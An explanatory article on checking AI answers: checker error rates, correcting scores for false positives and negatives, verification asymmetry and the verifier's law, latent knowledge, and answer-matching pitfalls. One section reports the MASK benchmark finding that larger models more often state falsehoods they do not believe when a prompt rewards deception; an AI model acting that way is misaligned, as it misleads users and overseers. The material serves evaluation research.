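# How the correctness of AI answers is checked, and how checking limits what can be learned from models

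## What it means to check an answer

Large language models will answer questions in almost any field. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so the people who build and use these models need ways to tell the two apart. They can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with a stored solution, run a sorting program to see whether it sorts a list, or wait a day to check a forecast of tomorrow's weather. They have no comparable way to check whether an economic plan would leave a country richer in fifty years.

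A *checkable question* is a question for which some available procedure, the *checker*, can decide whether an answer is correct. Much of the literature calls the checker a verifier. It takes a question and an answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. It may be a program, a second language model or a person. Many checkers compare the response with a stored answer, the *answer key*. A rule-based checker does this with hand-written rules for when two expressions are equivalent. A model-based checker, which researchers often call an LLM judge, is a language model that judges whether the response is correct.

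A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false negative*. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give examples of false negatives, such as rejecting "180 minutes" when the answer key says "3 hours", or an angle of 0.5π when the key says 90°. They tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. Over 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers.

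Checking an answer requires first deciding what "correct" means. If a model reaches the right number through a faulty derivation, a checker that looks only at the number will accept it. This is fine if only the number matters, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors, points out that it is a false positive if the test was supposed to measure reasoning.

### Truth, acceptance and belief

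Whether an answer is true, whether the checker accepts it and whether the model believes it are separate matters, even in ordinary cases. The model that wrote "180 minutes" gave a true answer, but the checker rejected it. If the answer key contains a common mistake, the checker accepts an answer that repeats it. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may give a true answer that the checker accepts, without having any belief about which option is right.

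Belief is the hardest of these to define, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 test items concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no facts. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions.

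This gives two measures. *Accuracy* compares the model's belief with the truth, and *honesty* compares its statement with its belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). An ordinary test measures neither, because it compares the model's statement with an answer key and so can't show whether a model that answered wrongly knew the right answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, between an answer that matches the facts and one that matches what the model thinks most probable.

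### Scoring a model and rewarding it

Checkers have two main uses, scoring and training. To score a model, researchers ask it a fixed set of questions, run the checker on the answers, and publish the share that the checker accepted. In training, they use the checker's verdicts to change the model.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is the training method that relies most directly on checkers. The model writes several responses to the same question. The checker compares each response with the answer key or, if the response is a program, runs it against tests. It gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The method is cheap because no person has to grade responses during training. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and adjusts the model to make responses above the average more likely and those below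 it less likely. If every response in the group gets the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi trace the method's name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The reward depends only on the model's answer and the answer key. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, with no term for how sure the model is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward and had it state a confidence with every answer. To compare it fairly with two differently trained versions, they kept only the questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. This model's average stated confidence was 1.00 on the right answers and 0.98 on the wrong ones, so it would have given a user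 almost no help in picking out the errors. Stated confidence is itself an output, however, and may be a poor guide to what the model believes.

### From the measured score to the true one

When a checker makes mistakes, the share of answers it accepts differs from the share that is correct, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Let p be the true share of correct answers. Let f be the false positive rate, meaning the share of *wrong* answers that the checker accepts, and n the false negative rate, the share of *correct* answers that it rejects. The checker accepts a fraction 1 − n of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so the measured score m is

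m = (1 − n)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − n)p.

Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Cai and colleagues that measured the error rates of two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. A model-based checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 600 right, so p is 60%. The rule-based checker accepts about 538 of the 600 correct answers and none of the 400 wrong ones, for a measured score of about 54%. The model-based checker accepts about 503 correct answers and 134 wrong ones, for a measured score of about 64%, so roughly a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong. The two scores differ by ten points only because of the choice of checker, since the model's answers are the same.

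The quantity 1 − f − n, the slope in the formula, has a name of its own: *J*, or Youden's index, a standard summary of how good a test is. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, as with a judge that accepts everything: f is then 100%, n is zero, and every model scores 100%. A negative J means that the checker accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. On MATH-500 the rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90 and the model-based checker about 0.50. A model that truly improves by ten points therefore appears to improve by nine points under the rules and by only five under the judge. (J reappears in training, where it scales the strength of the learning signal.)

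| True share correct | Rule-based checker (f = 0, n = 10.4%) | Model-based checker (f = 33.6%, n = 16.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

The model-based checker overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the switch happens when the true share of correct answers is f/(f + n), where f is the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts and n is the fraction of right answers it rejects. For this checker, that share is about 67%. Below it, the wrong answers accepted outnumber the right answers rejected, and above it the reverse is true. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer can underestimate a model's accuracy but cannot overestimate it.

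Anyone who knows f and n can run the formula backwards:

p = (m − f) / (1 − f − n) = (m − f) / J.

For the rule-based checker this gives 0.538/0.896, and for the model-based checker (0.637 − 0.336)/0.502. Both come to 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, which has the same problem of estimating how many people are ill from the share that an imperfect test finds positive.

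The inversion requires a J above zero and good estimates of f and n. These estimates come from a sample of answers whose correctness is already known, usually because people have labelled them. The inversion divides the sampling error in these estimates by J. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about 4 points on the corrected 60% from the rule-based checker. For the model-based checker the margin is about 11 points, so the corrected score could plausibly be anything from 49% to 71%. Both margins already assume unlimited test questions, so only more labelled answers would narrow them.

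The inversion also assumes that the checker errs at the same rates on the answers being scored as on the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, as long as the verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That condition is easy to break, for example when a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers. If the judge accepts 45% of the wrong answers instead of 33.6%, a true score of 60% is measured as 68%. Correcting with the old rates gives 69%, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

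In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. On mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that chance could explain. On biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The value of 0.09 is hard to distinguish from zero, and because the correction divides by J, it multiplies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both models produced, in the worst case, a confident finding that the better model was the worse one. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model before trusting any correction, but this requires much of the labelling that an automatic judge was meant to save.

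### Questions that nobody can check

The correction depends on someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones in the labelled sample. For some questions nobody can do this, including many of those where a capable model would be most useful.

*Elicitation* is any method meant to make a model show knowledge or ability that it already has. It may be as simple as rewording a prompt, or it may involve further training, as long as the training isn't meant to teach the model something new. The difficult case is *latent knowledge*, which is what a model knows about things that its questioner cannot observe or verify. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting it in 2021. Friedl and colleagues make explicit that "latent" means latent for the person asking, so the model may observe the thing directly or only infer it.

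One example is a drone that carries a camera and a laser range-finder. The drone's AI and its human operator receive the same data from both sensors. The operator cannot make sense of the raw range-finder points, but the AI can, so it may have a much better idea of an obstacle's size and distance. The developers cannot reward the AI for reporting the obstacle correctly when they have no independent way of finding out what is there.

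What is latent can change with the tools available. In 1846 astronomers calculated a position for Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check it by looking until Johann Gottfried Galle pointed a telescope at the spot that September. The calculated position was about one degree off.

A method for eliciting latent knowledge is hard to test if nobody can check the answers it produces. Researchers usually get around this with a *withheld answer key*. They choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from the method, and use them only to score the results.

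Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method of this kind, which trains a model on labels it produced itself. The labels are chosen so that each is predictable from the rest and no two contradict each other. On two of the three standard tasks they tried, the method did as well as training on the correct labels. They found this suspiciously good, so among other precautions they copied the questions into a new file without the correct labels and ran the method again from that file. The comparison is only meaningful if the method has no access to those labels.

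One of their tasks comes closer to testing latent knowledge than an ordinary test does. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one by the man. The correct answers are known because the bloggers stated their gender, but people can't reliably tell by reading the posts. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The elicited model reached about 80%, the same as a model trained on the true labels. A person checking its answers by judgement alone would have marked many of the correct ones wrong.

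This is still a stand-in, because somebody knew the answers, and a method that works on such questions could fail on questions whose answers nobody knows. The hidden key can also contain errors. For the mathematics task, Wen and colleagues wanted labels that covered the reasoning as well as the final number, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each solution's steps with a reference solution. That key is therefore partly the work of a model-based checker, which has its own f and n.

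## Why some questions are easier to check than others

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. A person can find them by trial division, dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until there is no remainder. This takes 23 divisions, ending at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get longer. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a thousandth of a second, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on nobody being able to do it.

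A sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. The solver may have to try many candidates, while the checker only confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. He also gives examples of tasks that take about as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers amounts to doing the addition again. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether the diet is good for people takes years.

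How hard it is to check a piece of work also depends on the claim being checked. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can quickly check that posting a photo works, but can't see whether the site would leak private messages to an attacker. An expert might need weeks to form an opinion on that.

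### Short certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists define this asymmetry precisely. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", generalised to grids of any size, the certificate is the completed grid. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check the answer by solving the problem, without using a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their answers harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

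The definition does not require "no" answers to have short proofs. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows how to give an equally short proof for every large puzzle that has no solution. Many of the claims people most want to check are negative in this way, such as the claim that a program has no security flaw or that no other plan would be cheaper.

Some negative claims do have short certificates. *Variation in Verification* (2025) mentions convex optimization, a family of problems about finding the best value within a set of limits. Suppose the goal is to make x + y as large as possible while keeping x + 2y at most 4 and 2x + y at most 5, and someone proposes x = 2 and y = 1, for a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can never exceed 3. The checker can therefore confirm that the proposal is the best possible without looking at the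 alternatives.

### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people draw too broad a lesson from NP. NP consists by definition of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the claim that checking is easier than solving for these problems is much weaker than the claim that it is easier in general.

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no checking procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt. Writing is easier because the writer can choose a simple program, while the checker has to handle any program that someone might submit.

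Paul Christiano replied that this matters little in practice. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. If they deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the checker can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler. Similarly, a checker can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter proposed that the writer supply a proof along with the program, and that the checker reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Both policies make checking easy, but they produce more false negatives, where the checker rejects correct work. This tradeoff is often reasonable, but it is a bad one if the most valuable answers are hard to follow.

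An answer can be much easier to check when it comes with the right evidence. For example, someone can multiply two primes and claim that the product has exactly two prime factors. A checker who sees only the product has to factor it, which is hard, but one who also receives the two primes can confirm the claim almost immediately.

Second, Wentworth argued that checking becomes hard when the writer is trying to get a bad answer accepted. A checker that works on typical submissions may fail on one designed to fool it. In Wentworth's view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

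Christiano accepted that finding a hidden flaw can be very hard, but argued that confirming it is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and Christiano found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. People could therefore use one AI system to search another's work for flaws and only confirm what it found. Wentworth doubted that the lack of counterexamples to Christiano's claim meant much, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm. A third participant objected that confirming one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left. In terms of NP, there is often a short certificate showing that a program has a flaw, but often no such certificate showing that it has none.

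In one sense, checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no problem is never harder than solving it, because the checker can always solve the problem and compare answers, as with the 900-digit sum. This only helps if the checker has the solver's abilities and information, and a person checking a more capable AI system may have neither. Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where a commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

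### The verifier's law

If some tasks are far easier to check than others, AI systems might be expected to improve fastest on those. Wei states this as the *verifier's law*: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The essay names five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

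- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the checker at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

The properties matter in training because a fast and scalable checker lets developers make many updates to a model, and a low-noise checker makes each update more likely to be an improvement. A graded reward gives the model something to learn from even when all its responses fail. Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Any arrangement is quick to check, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which has language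 models write programs and keeps the ones that score best, worked on this problem.

The law is hard to refute as stated. Verifiability has no unit, so "proportional" can't be taken literally, and a task that AI never solves may have been unsolvable. Wei makes the prediction testable by adding that solvable problems with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from checkable tasks, the ones AI solves will mostly be checkable too, whether or not checkability helps AI solve them. AI might have improved just as fast on tasks that are hard to check, but few benchmarks would measure that improvement.

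Rules for building benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) lists verifiability among the requirements for a good task. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, prefers tasks whose product a program can compare directly with a reference output. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management had 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, since benchmark builders favour fields with clear instructions and easily verifiable rewards. That explanation is plausible, though they did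 not measure how verifiable each field is.

Better evidence would compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how easy they are to check. The usual measure is the *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

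Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's set of tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4. The estimate is based on demonstrations and Greenblatt's own projects. In two of those projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The difference can't be attributed to ease of checking alone, because the tasks also need few new ideas.

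Greenblatt's explanation also differs from Wei's in that an easy check helps the model while it works, as well as helping developers during training. The model can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a mistake rarely ruins the whole project. Greenblatt thinks this helps more than the benefit to training does. If so, easy checking helps much less on tasks that only the developers can check than on tasks the model can check for itself.

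A more systematic test, in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026), found only small and uncertain effects. A language model rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its own score. The paper then examined whether four recent models did better on tasks with a given feature than human completion times predicted. One of the three features considered most promising beforehand had the opposite effect from the one expected. However, every task was a software task that a program could grade, so the test compared checkable tasks with slightly more checkable ones. That makes it a weak test of a law about the whole range of checkability.

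Kwa and colleagues had earlier scored tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make a task less like a tidy exercise. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If progress depended on how easily answers can be checked, and if messiness is a fair proxy for difficulty of checking, the gap between the two groups should have grown. *The length of horizons* raises the objection that none of the tasks were very messy.

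Problems whose answers are easy to check can still be hard to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%. The research organisation Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. That is very fast for problems of this age, and it fits Wei's prediction better than the 3% result did. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports on MirrorCode, a test in which models must rebuild a whole program and reproduce its output exactly. The leading model in mid-2026 scored 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

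The evidence fits a weaker law, in which an easy check helps a great deal once a model's answers are at least sometimes right or partly right. It doesn't show that models fail to improve on tasks that are hard to check. Because of that difficulty, few researchers have measured performance on those tasks and few developers train on them.

### What makes a check hard

Some answers can be checked, but checking them is expensive. To find out whether a change to a large training run makes it more efficient without harming the model, a company may have to pay for a large experiment. It can afford this for a few promising ideas, but not for the great many attempts it would need to check to train a model on this task with reinforcement learning.

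Other checks take time that money can't shorten. A developer can check a daily weather forecast 365 times a year, but can check a forecast of the economy in 2036 only once, ten years from now, when the model that made it will be long out of use. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by asking a model about events that have already happened, but after its training data ends. This doesn't work for a new diet, because nobody has followed it yet and there are no results to check against.

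Slow checking is dangerous when people act on an answer before the check is finished. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Doctors prescribed it in the late 1950s, including to pregnant women with nausea, and thousands of children had severe birth defects by the time researchers linked the defects to the drug in 1961.

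Vague criteria are a separate difficulty, because waiting doesn't necessarily remove them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has been done correctly. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it can still be easy to check. People agree on whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is difficult to write down what makes something a bus.

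On some tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call these *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. Judging what a set of experiments implies is often one of them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a medium called the aether. Asking more physicists would not have helped, because averaging many opinions removes random errors but not the ones everybody shares.

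People who know exactly what they want may also disagree with one another. Suppose that 60% of users would accept a summary of a report and 40% would reject it as too long, and that nothing in their requests shows which group a user belongs to. A checker that accepts the summary is wrong for 40% of users, and one that rejects it is wrong for 60%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no checker with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate when the right verdict depends on something absent from the input. Questions with several acceptable answers don't cause this problem, because a checker can accept them all.

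Sometimes only the model has the evidence. The person who multiplied two primes also knows something others don't, but can prove it by revealing the primes. The drone's AI can't prove its answer by sharing its range-finder data, because its operator can't interpret the data, even though the question would be easy for anyone who could go and look.

Finally, a test can be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Researchers can safely test the drug on cells in a dish instead, though the result may not carry over to people. Developers of an AI system that trades shares have steps in between, since they can let it manage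 pretend money before they give it real money.

The note argues that research on making AI safe may lack such steps, because nobody can release a superintelligent system, see whether it causes a catastrophe and then correct it. The alternative is to judge the research by whether it looks good to experts, but optimising for that may produce work that looks good and is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that trial and error normally corrects scientists' mistakes, as it eventually did with the aether, but here a mistake might be discovered only after it has done damage. How serious this is depends on whether results from tests on weaker systems also hold for stronger ones. A commenter on the note was more hopeful, because AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between successive models.

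A vague criterion can sometimes be replaced with a slow and noisy measurement. For example, it is hard to say what makes a document about a company's culture good, but a company could in principle measure how such documents affect its profits. This might still be an improvement.

### Doing the work in advance

Many answers are easy to check because somebody has already done the hard work. Wei points out that a math competition problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and that a good set of tests can replace a tedious reading of a program's code. Preparation doesn't always remove so much of the work. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a checker with a list of famous ones can quickly confirm many answers, but still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

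Whether the preparation saves time depends on how many answers there are to check. If writing a set of tests takes 40 hours and reading one program carefully takes one hour, the tests start to save time after about 40 programs. A training run may require checking hundreds of thousands of programs, so its developers have little choice but to prepare the check in advance.

A program can sometimes check answers to a question that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems contains only problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a program can check. In March 2026, Epoch AI announced in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that AI had solved one of them, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to settle. Such problems are a minority. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*,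 mathematicians present most new results as written proofs, which are difficult to verify.

The preparation is slow, skilled work. Contributors to Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents, spent thousands of hours writing and reviewing hundreds of tasks, according to Bercovich. Even then, the checks may be bad. *Veritas* (2026) notes that when 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, 68.3% were eliminated. AI can do part of this work. In an experiment described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent took 5% of the time an expert did to build a checker 70% as good, but it struggled to find the design decisions that mattered most.

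*Benchmarking real work* (May 2026) suggests a faster way to check AI answers on fuzzy tasks. An engineer saves a copy of a project before starting a task, does the work, and then gives the same task to an AI agent. Having just done the work, the engineer should be able to judge the agent's version in less than 5% of the time it took to prepare the task. The method wouldn't cover tasks such as writing a strategy, where even someone who has just done the work may not know whether they did it well.

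Preparing a check also means deciding in advance what to look at. Hua (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined three benchmarks and found that the checks in each covered less than the tasks required. For example, in 13 of the 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, an AI agent could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test.

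## Comparing an answer with a key

An answer key is the simplest check to prepare in advance. Once someone has written the key, a program only has to check whether the model's answer means the same thing. A person can easily see that "so the probability is 0.5" matches a key of 1/2, but a program usually needs four steps. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it by removing differences in notation, tests whether it is equivalent to the key, and returns a verdict. Each step can go wrong, even when the key is right.

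### From response to verdict

Models rarely reply with a bare answer, so the program first has to find the answer in the response. Test designers usually ask the model to put it in a fixed place, such as a box drawn with LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for most mathematics. If the answer isn't there, the program may fall back on a rule like "take the last number". That rule extracts 2 instead of 15 from "The pole is 15 m long, to 2 significant figures". Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift scores by up to 10 points on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

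Next the program removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, a trailing full stop, or different LaTeX commands that draw the same fraction at different sizes. It can reject correct answers if it removes too little and accept wrong ones if it removes too much. For example, a program that deletes units can match "15 m" with "15", but it can also match "15 m" with "15 cm".

Normalization doesn't make 1/2 and 0.5 identical, so the program also needs a test of equality. What counts as equal depends on the question. The solutions of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 are 1 and 2 in either order, but the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different. The equation sin x = 0 has the solutions nπ for every integer n, and a model that writes kπ for every integer k gives the same answer. But if a question defines n as the number of sides of a polygon, an answer that uses k in place of n is wrong. A program given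 only the two answers can't tell these cases apart.

Checkers sometimes fail to return a verdict. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checker configurations by giving them correct answers in different notations. One failed to parse 12.7% of these answers but accepted the rest. If a test script treats a missing verdict as a rejection, each parsing failure on a correct answer becomes a false negative. A parsing failure on a wrong answer then looks like a correct rejection, which can hide the checker's weakness.

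### Multiple choice

Test designers can avoid most of these difficulties by listing options and asking the model to choose one by letter, but the letter doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a test with four options per question, and picks at random on the rest. It gets a quarter of the remaining 60% right by luck, so its score is

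0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55.

If the test is meant to measure knowledge, its false positive rate f is 25% and its false negative rate n is zero. The usual correction recovers (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 40%. With ten options, the same model would score 46%.

The correction fails if the model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can eliminate two of the three wrong options on every other question. It guesses right on half of those questions, so it scores 70%, which the correction reduces to 60% rather than 40%.

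The options can give away even more than this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option *without seeing the question*. They then tested it on questions held back from the training:

| Test | Random guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
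| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. This made random guessing much less successful, but the trained model scored slightly higher than on MMLU, perhaps because machine-written wrong answers are easy to recognise. These figures don't show that models use such shortcuts when they can see the question. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

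A model can also use the options legitimately by working backwards from each one, as a student might substitute four numbers into an equation to see which one solves it. Checking a few candidates is often easier than finding an answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from SuperGPQA questions in mathematics and engineering whose answers are formulas, sets or similar objects. OpenAI's o3's score fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3% to 53.7%. Random guessing among ten options would explain only about 3 points of o3's drop.

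Chandak and colleagues also compared verdicts question by question. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest MATH problems both with and without options, and used Scott's π to measure how well the two sets of verdicts agreed. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and here it was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without options.

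In another version, the model saw one option at a time and had to accept the right one and reject the others. It scored about 50%, close to its 52% on free responses, but π was only 0.43. A test can therefore measure a model's overall accuracy closely and still often be wrong about which questions the model can answer.

### Exact match and numeric tolerance

When a question doesn't come with answer options, the strictest comparison is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is the same string as the key after normalization. This works well when there is only one natural way to write the answer. For example, every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that AI developers often use as a test, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program is unlikely to misread such an answer, and a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But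 the test can't include questions whose answer is a formula, a set or a sentence.

For decimals, many checkers accept any response that is close enough to the key. One configuration in Xin's audit accepts responses within 0.01% of the key, so it rejects 1,001 when the key is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin tested it on 1,287 answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more and rejected all the others. Its overall false positive rate of 16% is therefore just the share of keys that were 10,000 or more.

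Requiring an exact match suits counting problems, where an answer that is off by one is wrong, but it is too strict for a model that rounds 1/3 to 0.333, an error of 0.1%. A fixed absolute tolerance can be too loose. A margin of 0.01 is negligible when the key is 10,000, but when the key is 0.001, it accepts 0.002, twice the correct value. It would be better to compare whole numbers exactly and apply a tolerance only where the question allows rounding.

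### Symbolic equivalence

A checker needs algebra to compare formulas. Math-Verify, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, parses both answers into mathematical expressions and uses a computer algebra system to test whether they are equal. One way to do this is to subtract one expression from the other and see whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

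Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are equal if they may combine a few ordinary functions, including the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Checkers also have limited time. In Xin's audit, the limit was five seconds per comparison.

Equality can also be the wrong test. If a question asks for the factors of x² + 2x + 1, a model that just repeats the expression has written something equal to the key without factoring anything.

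Researchers usually describe these checkers by their *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and their *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which equals 1 − n. Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical training sets and found near-perfect precision but an average recall of only 86%. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the key, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000. The recall figures come from the responses of one strong model.

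Recall fell to 78% on one of the harder sets. It was below 60% on general science questions, and the Hugging Face checker recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. The drop in recall would make progress look smaller than it is. If a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while the checker's recall falls from 95% to 85%, the measured score rises only from 57% to 59.5%.

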